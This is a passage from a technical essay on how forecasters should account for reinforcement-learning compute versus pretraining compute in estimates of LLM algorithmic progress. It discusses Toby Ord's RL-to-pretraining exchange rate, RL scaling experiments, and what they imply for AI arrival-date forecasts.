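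The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives this interval, citing a 2024 study for efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year. Its example of greater efficiency is GPT-5, but OpenAI probably made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 mainly through post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two figures similar to this estimate, Amodei's guess of about 4x a year and a figure of about 3x a year based on the falling price of open models. They measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

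### Compute needed for a fixed benchmark score

Benchmarks capture more of what people want from a model, but most become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability score and each benchmark has a difficulty score, and a model should get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same method.

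To separate software from compute, they assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. Llama 3.1 alone implies about 20 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50.

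RL affects this estimate. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The Llama families have no clear reasoning models, so k reflects the effect of pretraining compute, and any further gain from RL is counted in b.

However, F leaves out most RL compute. Epoch's database includes RL compute where it has a figure, but Epoch AI says there is so little public data on post-training that its compute estimates largely reflect pretraining. If F leaves out an RL stage as large as pretraining, b is too high by 0.168 × ln(2), or about 0.12, which is nearly five months of measured software progress.

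Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, because the compute of the larger models they learned from would otherwise go uncounted. They couldn't do this perfectly, since developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

It's not clear that RL caused all of the recent speed-up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that frontier capability scores began rising almost twice as fast in about April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1. It describes the change as roughly coinciding with reasoning models and more RL. The date may be wrong, because the method falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time in tests on simulated data.

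Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

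Scher uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, so his estimate includes the full benefit of RL and the benefit of longer thinking. His compute figures generally leave out post-training and inference. He thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of these models. If so, leaving it out changes those models' compute figures by less than 0.04 OOM. The change would be larger for more recent models with large RL stages.

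He also kept distilled models, reasoning that anyone trying to catch up can learn from models that already exist. That makes sense for predicting how quickly a capability will spread, but less sense for predicting when someone will first reach a new one, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

One of Scher's checks compares two Qwen models released about 7.5 months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth as much training compute. The base versions were about equally capable, but the newer model was clearly better with reasoning switched on. It also cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens. A commenter objected that training compute used to be a good proxy for cost but no longer is for reasoning models. Scher compared reasoning training to the invention of the Transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress, but accepted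 that the extra inference might make the comparison unfair.

Estimates like this are also very sensitive to individual models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that one-month gain over a year would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. xAI had used an unusually large amount of RL compute for Grok 4, so part of the apparent gain may be a difference in how the two companies used RL.

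### The compute-equivalent gain of a technique

Researchers can also measure one technique at a time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) does this for techniques applied after pretraining. It measures each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve the model as much as the technique does. For example, a technique that improves a model as much as using five times the training compute has a gain of 5.

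InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained partly with RL on human preferences, had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and over 130 on some language benchmarks, but no gain on many others. A single figure for the value of RL therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

InstructGPT's extra training took about 0.31% as much compute as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues list this extra compute separately from the gain and don't include it in compute, C. The omission hardly matters at 0.31%, but it would for a large RL stage. If RL has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and uses as much compute as pretraining, the tenfold gain combines a doubling of compute with only a fivefold rise in software efficiency.

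Distillation has the same problem. Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations gave a gain of about 10 and took about 2.5% as much compute as training the small model, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses o1's improvement over GPT-4o as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. By that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times more pretraining compute to match o1. Ho and Berg think OpenAI used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o.

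Some of the gain came from o1 spending longer on each question. One estimate of how much comes from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. Measured in orders of magnitude, training and extended thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. If that is also true of o1, its ninefold gain is roughly a threefold gain from RL multiplied by a threefold gain from inference.

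The table shows where different accounting methods put the gain from GPT-4o to o1, which is about 1.0 OOM.

| Method | OOMs due to software | OOMs due to training compute | OOMs due to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA score, counting only pretraining compute | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA score, counting all training compute | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| GPQA score, with RL and inference as separate inputs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

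The first row assumes that RL leaves prediction error unchanged. The last row assumes that OpenAI already knew how to do this kind of RL and only had to pay for the compute. But OpenAI had to develop the method, so some of the 0.5 belongs under software. That share should be smaller for later models that use more RL with a similar method.

Distillation can hide the effect of RL. DeepSeek used V3 as the base model for R1, but it had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, built on the older V2.5. V3 therefore already had some of the benefits of RL, so comparing it with R1 understates them. Estimates of V3's pretraining efficiency are too high, because they include gains from RL compute that DeepSeek used on another model.

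### The case for counting RL as algorithmic progress

In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that forecasters should measure progress on the tasks that matter, such as autonomous software engineering with a large inference budget. Prediction error does not capture improvements in RL, in the choice of training data or in the software that surrounds a model.

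Greenblatt estimates that algorithmic progress on these tasks was about 4.5x a year over the previous two years, compared with the standard figure of 3x, and he is sympathetic to much higher figures. He describes the 4.5x as a best guess from eyeballing how much extra compute helps. He also estimates that training compute will grow 3.5x a year, so effective compute would grow about 16x a year.

He also thinks progress on prediction error has slowed to somewhat below 3 times a year, partly because companies shifted their attention to RL. If so, a forecaster can't simply multiply the old rate of 3 by the gains from RL, because some of those gains came at the expense of progress in pretraining.

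His main argument is that total compute can't explain recent progress. He thinks a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods wouldn't be much worse than o3, which was among the best models when he wrote. Someone who treats total compute as the only compute input has to attribute to algorithms nearly all of the improvement from GPT-4 to o3.

But developers can greatly change how they use compute while the total stays constant. Greenblatt guesses that OpenAI used about as much chip time on RL for o3 as it had used to pretrain GPT-4, and he cites OpenAI's report that it used ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1. Gains from this shift slow once there is little room left to increase RL's share of compute, whereas developers can in principle keep finding better algorithms. His figure of 4.5 may therefore fit 2023 to 2025 well but be too high for later years. Extrapolating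 it would repeat the mistake of the forecaster in the earlier example, who extrapolates RL's gains as software progress.

Greenblatt leaves open how much of the improvement from o1 to o3 was algorithmic, because OpenAI probably had to build many new RL environments (tasks with ways to score them). He wouldn't count environments as algorithmic progress if people build them by hand on a large scale or a company buys them. They don't multiply the value of compute as a better algorithm does, and a company can keep accumulating them by spending more, as it can with chips. If AI models generate the environments, he thinks it's reasonable to count the compute used to make them as training compute.

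### Software progress that depends on scale

Greenblatt's accounting treats software as if it can improve separately from compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that much of the measured progress in pretraining depended on compute.

The experiments used small language models of different sizes, including both Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The later refinements tested, such as new optimisers and activation functions, improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, and by about the same amount at every scale. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, as in the comparison in the first section, and extrapolating it to 2023 budgets gave a factor of 352.

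Developers also learned to divide compute better between parameters and training text, which gave another factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes account for 88% of the gains between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The rate of progress depends on the reference model. In one calculation, modern models trained with ever more compute become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their growth rate relative to Transformers is zero.

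*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the effect with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is larger than T, then C equals T², so a tenfold increase in compute raises C a hundredfold. The usual method, dividing C by T, would then show a tenfold software improvement even though nobody improved the algorithms. Under these conditions, a sudden jump in A would not raise C until developers had enough compute to use it.

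The paper suggests another explanation for Gundlach's result. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and needed them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

RL may help more when the base model is better, and its gains may also require growing RL compute. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and the chess experiments described earlier found that RL achieved more in better-pretrained models. Some of the gain that Greenblatt credits to algorithms may therefore come from the pretraining compute that made RL worthwhile.

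Gundlach and colleagues leave RL out of their study and mention only that it might have further scale-dependent effects. Their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and they extrapolated the results to about 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. So the study is a good reason not to assume that software progress would continue at the same rate if compute were fixed, but it can't show how much of RL's contribution would stop.

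### What the forecasting models use

The older models mostly rely on estimates that don't include reasoning RL.

| Model | Source of the software growth rate | How RL enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors and Davidson's takeoff model | Each author's estimate, lowered because benchmarks may overstate progress | As ordinary compute |
| Direct Approach | 0.4 OOM a year from image recognition, with an adjustment | As ordinary compute |
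| GATE | 70% a year, from studies of image recognition and language modelling | As ordinary compute |
| AI Futures Model | The forecasters' estimate for 2024 | As compute, and possibly also as software |

Counting RL as ordinary compute avoids double counting but can leave out most of its benefit. For o1, this method would attribute at most 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) of the 1.0 OOM gain to compute.

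A forecaster who updates one of these models with a recent software estimate can make the opposite mistake and count RL compute twice. Suppose a developer keeps pretraining constant and raises RL from 10% to 100% of pretraining compute within a year. Total compute rises by a factor of 2/1.1, or 0.26 OOM. If the software estimate counts only pretraining compute, it already includes that year's gains from RL, so multiplying it by growth in total compute counts the 0.26 OOM a second time. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 times a year and Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times both carry this risk, because their compute figures leave out most RL.

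The AI Futures Model is less exposed, because its calibration to time horizons cancels the error until growth in compute or research effort changes.

To avoid both mistakes, a forecaster has to treat RL compute the same way in the software estimate and the compute trend. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold software progress a year is meant to account for all training compute, so it can be combined with a compute total that includes RL. But its interval is wide, and there is hardly any data on post-training to narrow it. The main published growth rate for post-training alone that Epoch knows of is 3 times a year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

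Several estimates of the returns to software research use the older figure of 3 times a year for algorithmic progress. Epoch notes that replacing it with 10 would raise those estimates several-fold. But if part of the difference between 3 and 10 comes from growth in RL compute, the higher figure counts some gains from added compute as gains from research.

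## How much pretraining compute is reinforcement learning compute worth?

To tell added compute apart from better research, a forecaster needs an exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute. Toby Ord made the best-known estimate in October 2025, arguing that RL compute has to grow a millionfold to improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute does. That is three OOMs of RL for one of pretraining, the rate used in the earlier example of a forecaster who picks the wrong formula.

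### How Ord gets from charts to an exchange rate

No developer has published an experiment that directly measures how much pretraining compute RL compute is worth. Ord instead compares RL and pretraining with the compute a model uses to answer each question.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both give o1's score on AIME, the competition maths problems. In one, OpenAI plotted the score against the compute it had used for RL, and in the other against the compute o1 used per answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord reads both as logarithmic scales covering about two OOMs. He then reasons as follows:

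1. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rises from about 20% to 80%. Other models have similar slopes, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of AIME problems.
2. With 100 times more RL compute, the score rises only from about 33% to 66%, which is roughly half the slope. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times more RL. A chart from the launch of o3 agrees, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL.
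3. An OOM of RL is therefore worth half an OOM of inference, so ten times more RL achieves about as much as three times more inference.
4. Two earlier estimates, one of them Epoch's, equate 1,000 times more inference with 100 times more training compute.
5. Matching 100 times more pretraining takes three OOMs of inference, and therefore six of RL. Ord thinks of this as one GPT generation, because OpenAI increased pretraining about a hundredfold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

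The fourth step matters as much as the charts. It is the trade-off between training and inference that GATE calls m, and Ord's figures imply an m of 1.5. Published estimates of m vary a lot, and his exchange rate varies with them.

| OOMs of inference worth one OOM of pretraining (m) | OOMs of RL worth one OOM of pretraining | RL increase worth 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 times |
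| 1.5 (Ord) | 3 | 1,000,000 times |
| 2 (GATE's default) | 4 | 100,000,000 times |

Ord also checks his rate against released models. OpenAI used about ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. This would fit his rate if OpenAI used ten times more RL compute for GPT-5 than for o3, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

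These checks probably overstate how much RL compute is worth. OpenAI presumably improved its data and methods between models, and Ord's comparison attributes those gains to RL compute. The o1 charts may have a similar problem. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and if o1's did too, some of the gain in the RL chart came from extra inference.

### Large gains for little compute

Ord thinks RL's main contribution has been to let models use much longer answers productively. To separate this from the improvement at a fixed length, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base model. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

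| Test | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share due to longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg got their roughly even split between the two causes by switching off the newer model's extended thinking, but the newer model still wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord's method corrects for this difference in output length, but it covers one pair of models, and the straight line for OTIS Mock AIME can't be right for scores near 0% or 100%.

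How much of the improvement to attribute to RL depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't have used 30 times more tokens well, so the longer answers are in a sense a result of RL too. But a developer pays for those answers every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile for developers because they started with so little of it. Suppose that going from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. OpenAI would then have used 9% more training compute and gained as much as it would have from tripling the inference compute for every question.

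By July 2025, xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that its RL compute had matched its pretraining compute. This is the basis for Ord's estimate, mentioned earlier, of a millionfold increase in RL for at most double the total cost of training. His other figures account for about five of those six OOMs. On OpenAI's charts, o3 is four OOMs above the first point, and if its RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, matching pretraining would take one more OOM.

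Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and a millionfold increase would multiply it by about 500,000. Ord rounds this to a million and calculates that xAI would have to replace each of Grok 4's 200,000 chips with five new data centres as large as the original, then use five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training achieved far more per FLOP than extra pretraining would have. This is compatible with Ord's view, because Epoch is describing the value of an extra FLOP when RL is a small part of training, while Ord is describing the value of an extra OOM. If three OOMs of RL compute are worth one OOM of pretraining compute, a FLOP of RL is worth more than a FLOP of pretraining until RL compute reaches a third of pretraining compute, and less after that.

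### How much a model can learn from each token

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that one reason for RL's low returns is that it gives a model very little information per token. In pretraining, the model sees the right token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model well into pretraining can already guess much of that, which leaves perhaps 3 bits to learn.

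As a check, Ord notes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that OpenAI trained it on about 10¹³ tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token.

In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. It gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, the grade is so predictable that it carries about 0.08 bits. Ord considers attempts of over 10,000 tokens typical of training in o1's time, and even a full bit spread over that many tokens is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person an hour and a half might need a million tokens, in which case RL would give about three million times less information per token than pretraining.

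These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against relying on them too much. A model may learn much less than 3 bits from a token of web text, and some of what it learns is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Developers can also grade partial success, which gives the model more than one bit.

Ord uses the argument mainly to explain why RL can be so inefficient and still produce big gains. He guesses that RL gives models deep ability in the areas developers train on, such as maths and coding, but adds much less breadth than pretraining did.

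### Disagreement over the slope

A commenter on Ord's argument pointed out that low information per token can't by itself produce a rate of three to one. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right but keep the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient relative to pretraining as training goes on. The commenter suggested this could happen because attempts get longer, grades get more predictable as the model improves, or the model overfits to its training tasks.

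Ord accepted the point and tried to work out how much the growing length of attempts would explain. In DeepSeek's training of R1, attempts grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, an OOM of compute raises ability half as much as it would with attempts of constant length. The commenter generalised this to show that if length grows as the number of steps to the power k, the gain per OOM falls by a factor of k + 1.

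This explains a rate of two to one, if ability does depend on steps in this way. The commenter guessed that 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of RL compute are worth one of pretraining compute. He thought Ord's data made RL look worse than it will be, because RL compute was so cheap at first that developers increased it faster than they built new tasks, and models overfitted. He argued that as compute gets more expensive, it will make sense to spend relatively more on tasks, and the slope should move towards that of pretraining. This economic argument is plausible, but he had no measurements of the effect.

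The table shows what each rate would imply if it held at every scale. The last column also assumes that a FLOP costs the same in either stage.

| OOMs of RL worth one OOM of pretraining | Pretraining increase that a tenfold RL increase is worth | RL increase worth 100 times more pretraining | Best RL share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 1,000 times | 40% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 10,000 times | 33% |
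| 3 | 2.2 times | 1,000,000 times | 25% |

The rate matters a lot to a developer that plans to scale up RL alone, but much less to one deciding how to split its compute between RL and pretraining. Even at Ord's rate, a quarter of training compute should go to RL. Another commenter expected the real share to be higher, perhaps 70%, because RL teaches skills that models can't learn from text, and because there won't be enough text for training runs of around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

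Lifland's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5, mentioned earlier, is also an objection to measuring everything in inference. His group's model puts four OOMs of effective compute between the two. By Ord's rates, GPT-4 could make up the difference with six OOMs more inference if the gain came from pretraining, or two if it came from RL. But on METR's chart of time horizon against tokens used, GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes, which cost roughly the same with either model. GPT-5 goes past two hours, which GPT-4o can't reach with any number of tokens.

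This weakens the fourth step of Ord's derivation, since the trade-off between training and inference evidently depends on how hard the task is. It doesn't show whether Ord's rate is too high or too low. GPT-5 had far more RL than GPT-4o, and possibly better pretraining, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### What happens when researchers control the experiment

OpenAI's charts omit most of the information needed to check them. Researchers have since run experiments that vary only the amount of RL, with the model and data held fixed.

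Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how performance rises with RL compute. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems they had held back. The results fitted this curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

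R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited RL, and C is RL compute. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 chip-hours.

On a curve like this, the value of another OOM of RL compute depends on how much the developer has already used. The table shows how much of the total possible gain a model has made at each level of compute.

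| RL compute | B = 0.3 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of C_mid | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times C_mid | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 times C_mid | 80% | 99% | almost 100% |

Ord reads the o1 chart as rising from 33% to 66% over two OOMs, which matches the column for B = 0.3. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues' recipe had a B of about 2, so their models improved much faster than o1 and made nearly all of their gain within two OOMs.

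The difference probably arises because Khatri and colleagues trained on the same problems over and over, while OpenAI probably kept adding new and harder ones. If so, the slope Ord measured depends on both RL compute and how quickly OpenAI built tasks. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because one set comes from AIME and the other from problems similar to the training data.

Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, A. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, and larger batches and longer answers also helped. These gains fit poorly into models like GATE, in which better software multiplies the value of compute, because no amount of compute would have taken the old recipe past 0.52.

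Khatri and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout. It outperformed the small model while using one-sixth as much RL compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. This suggests RL achieves more on a stronger base model, though the two models differ in more than the amount of pretraining. They left the relationship between RL and pretraining compute for future work.

Even for well-known models, the amount of RL compute is uncertain. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, whereas Epoch puts it at 20%. Different units don't seem to explain the gap, because RL's share should be larger in chip-hours than in FLOP, yet the chip-hour estimate is the smaller one. An exchange rate estimated from R1-Zero therefore has an uncertainty of about 0.7 orders of magnitude from the RL compute alone.

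### Whether gains continue at larger scale

Developers report that gains from RL continue through long training runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a reasoning model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens and then trained with RL for thousands of steps. Microsoft calls the gains log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points.

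But during the longest run, on science and maths, Microsoft switched to newer base models, raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and fixed problems in its training software, so the steady line includes gains from better pretraining and better methods. Steps with longer answers also use more compute, so the line would be flatter if plotted against compute instead of steps.

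When Microsoft switched base models, it collected about a million answers that earlier models had written during RL and trained the new base model on them. This recovered most of the progress without repeating the RL. Developers therefore don't need to spend all the RL compute again for each new base model, as a simple account would suggest. Some of the gains from earlier RL carry over, much as a better algorithm does.

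Microsoft's experience shows why the supply of training tasks could lag behind compute. Microsoft trained only on problems the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time, so problems stop being useful as the model improves. For coding tasks, it started with 102 million proposed code changes from public GitHub projects, of which only 4.87 million passed the first filters. It then had to build a working test environment for each one it used and discard those that failed.

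Two curves can also fit the same data and give different forecasts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps and fitted both a straight line against the logarithm of compute and the curve with a ceiling. The two fits were often almost identical. Training then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The version trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on maths and coding began to level off. Predictions were accurate for maths but less so for coding and planning tasks.

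Doubling the compute adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude, and forecasters often need to extrapolate over several. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that both formulas approximate the effects of RL well over a limited range. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about which formula will hold beyond that range.

The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied both kinds of compute, so the law that the researchers fitted shows how the exchange rate could change with scale. The slope of its line for RL rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, T. In simplified form:

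score = a + p × log T + (b + q × log T) × log C

Here C is RL compute, and both logarithms count OOMs above a reference amount. For a model of a given size, T is proportional to pretraining compute. An OOM of RL is then worth this many OOMs of pretraining:

(b + q × log T) / (p + q × log C)

With made-up values of b = 5, p = 10 and q = 2, an OOM of RL is worth 0.50 OOM of pretraining at the reference point. It is worth 0.42 after a tenfold increase in RL, or 0.70 after a tenfold increase in pretraining instead. If this pattern holds for large language models, Ord's three-to-one rate applies to one moment in 2025, and the rate will get worse for developers that scale up RL without scaling up pretraining.

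### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. This seems at first to contradict Ord, because GPT-5 is clearly better at reasoning.

Ord's rates predict that GPT-5 would outperform GPT-4.5 even if its base model had no more pretraining than GPT-4. OpenAI used about ten times more pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4, or one order of magnitude (OOM). If Ord is right that GPT-5 had ten times more RL compute than o3, its RL compute was about five OOMs above the first point on OpenAI's charts. At three OOMs of RL to one of pretraining, that is worth about 1.7 OOMs of pretraining.

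The comparison counts against adding RL and pretraining compute without weighting them. With software efficiency held constant, the generic formula predicts that the model with less total compute will be worse. A forecaster can keep the formula by assuming that software improved a great deal in the few months between the two releases, but that attributes the gains from RL compute to software, which has the problems described earlier.

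Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 is a poor test of anything more precise. GPT-4.5 isn't a reasoning model, so GPT-5 also benefits from longer answers, and no one outside OpenAI knows how large GPT-5's base model is. One commenter argued that people were disappointed in GPT-4.5 largely because they compared it with o3, which had a lot of RL, and because they expected a tenfold increase in pretraining to have the effect of a hundredfold one. A better test would include a version of GPT-4.5 with as much RL as GPT-5, which should be considerably better than either model if RL and pretraining are complements.

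### Time horizons and total training compute

Another test of a single compute total is how well it predicts time horizons. In 2025, one forecaster compared METR's 50% time horizons with Epoch's estimates of training compute. Across all the models in his data, ten times more compute went with a horizon about five times longer. When he used only GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the fit was much better and the factor was 3.2.

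He extrapolated the first line to estimate that an AI would need about 10³⁵ FLOP to do tasks that take a person 100 years. He estimated that half a million of Nvidia's newest chips running for a year would provide at most 10³¹ FLOP, enough for tasks that take a person about two and a half months.

A commenter objected that training should not be reduced to one number once developers had started to use RL heavily. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have longer horizons than the line through the four GPT models predicts from their total compute.

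On the GPT line, a model with a horizon 3.2 times longer than predicted looks as if it had ten times as much training compute as its developer used. RL would have this effect, but so would any other improvement since GPT-4. Qwen2 72B had about as much compute as GPT-3.5 and a much longer horizon, without comparable reasoning training. The objection is probably right, but the gap above the line can't be used to calculate what RL compute is worth.

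The forecaster later decided that his regression was no longer relevant, because horizons had grown faster since reasoning models appeared and Epoch had no accurate compute figures for the newest closed models. A regression on the early GPT models leaves out RL, and one on recent models would need compute figures that developers keep secret.

### Does RL add abilities or draw out existing ones?

If RL only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, the gains from RL should stop once the model uses all of it. Developers would then need more pretraining to go further, so RL and pretraining would be complements. If RL can teach a model to do things its base model couldn't, more RL could partly make up for less pretraining.

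Researchers usually test whether RL gives a model new abilities by letting the base model attempt each problem many times. If the base model solves a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, it arguably had the ability already. RL can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts.

| | Solved in one attempt, before RL | Solved in one attempt, after RL | Solved within 1,024 attempts, before RL | Solved within 1,024 attempts, after RL |
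|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 0.5% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Average | 15% | 30% | almost 100% | 50% |

Cheng and colleagues found this pattern more often than any other, especially in maths, and it agrees with earlier work. One exception was BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved. RL on maths problems raised the model's success rate on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Khatri and colleagues also cite a study in which long RL training led a small model to solution strategies that its base model lacked.

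Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. After RL, it used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at that question.

This may not be a new ability, because 16 attempts is a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of the 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making rare strategies more common. Solving more problems after RL therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything new.

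On easy puzzles in the chess experiments, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had been very unlikely to choose, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

The distinction between "almost never" and "never" has limited practical importance. If a base model finds the right answer once in a million attempts, a user would need about a million attempts and a way to recognise the right one. RL that makes the answer common is therefore valuable, even if every step was already possible. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask whether pretraining affects how much RL can achieve. In the chess experiments and those using ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues' recipe, better or larger base models gained more from RL. This suggests that pretraining and RL are complements, although the largest of these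 runs is small by the standards of leading developers.

The answer may also differ by skill. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Microsoft found that training on science and maths problems improved its model's multi-step coding and tool use, but training on coding and tool use didn't improve its science and maths. Ord's rate comes from competition maths, where grading is easy and developers have concentrated their RL. For work that developers don't train on directly, RL compute may be worth less than he estimates.

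## How the choice changes forecasts of arrival dates

An exchange rate gives the value of extra RL compute. To forecast an arrival date, a forecaster also has to know how long developers can keep increasing RL compute faster than total compute.

### The RL runway

The RL runway ends when RL compute catches up with pretraining compute, so its length depends on how far behind RL starts and how fast each is growing:

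years of runway = log₁₀(P / R) / (growth of R − growth of P)

RL compute that grows tenfold every four months gains 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, while pretraining compute that grows fourfold a year gains 0.6. A gap of 2 OOMs between them then closes in 2 / (3 − 0.6) = 0.83 years, or ten months. The table gives this runway in months for other cases.

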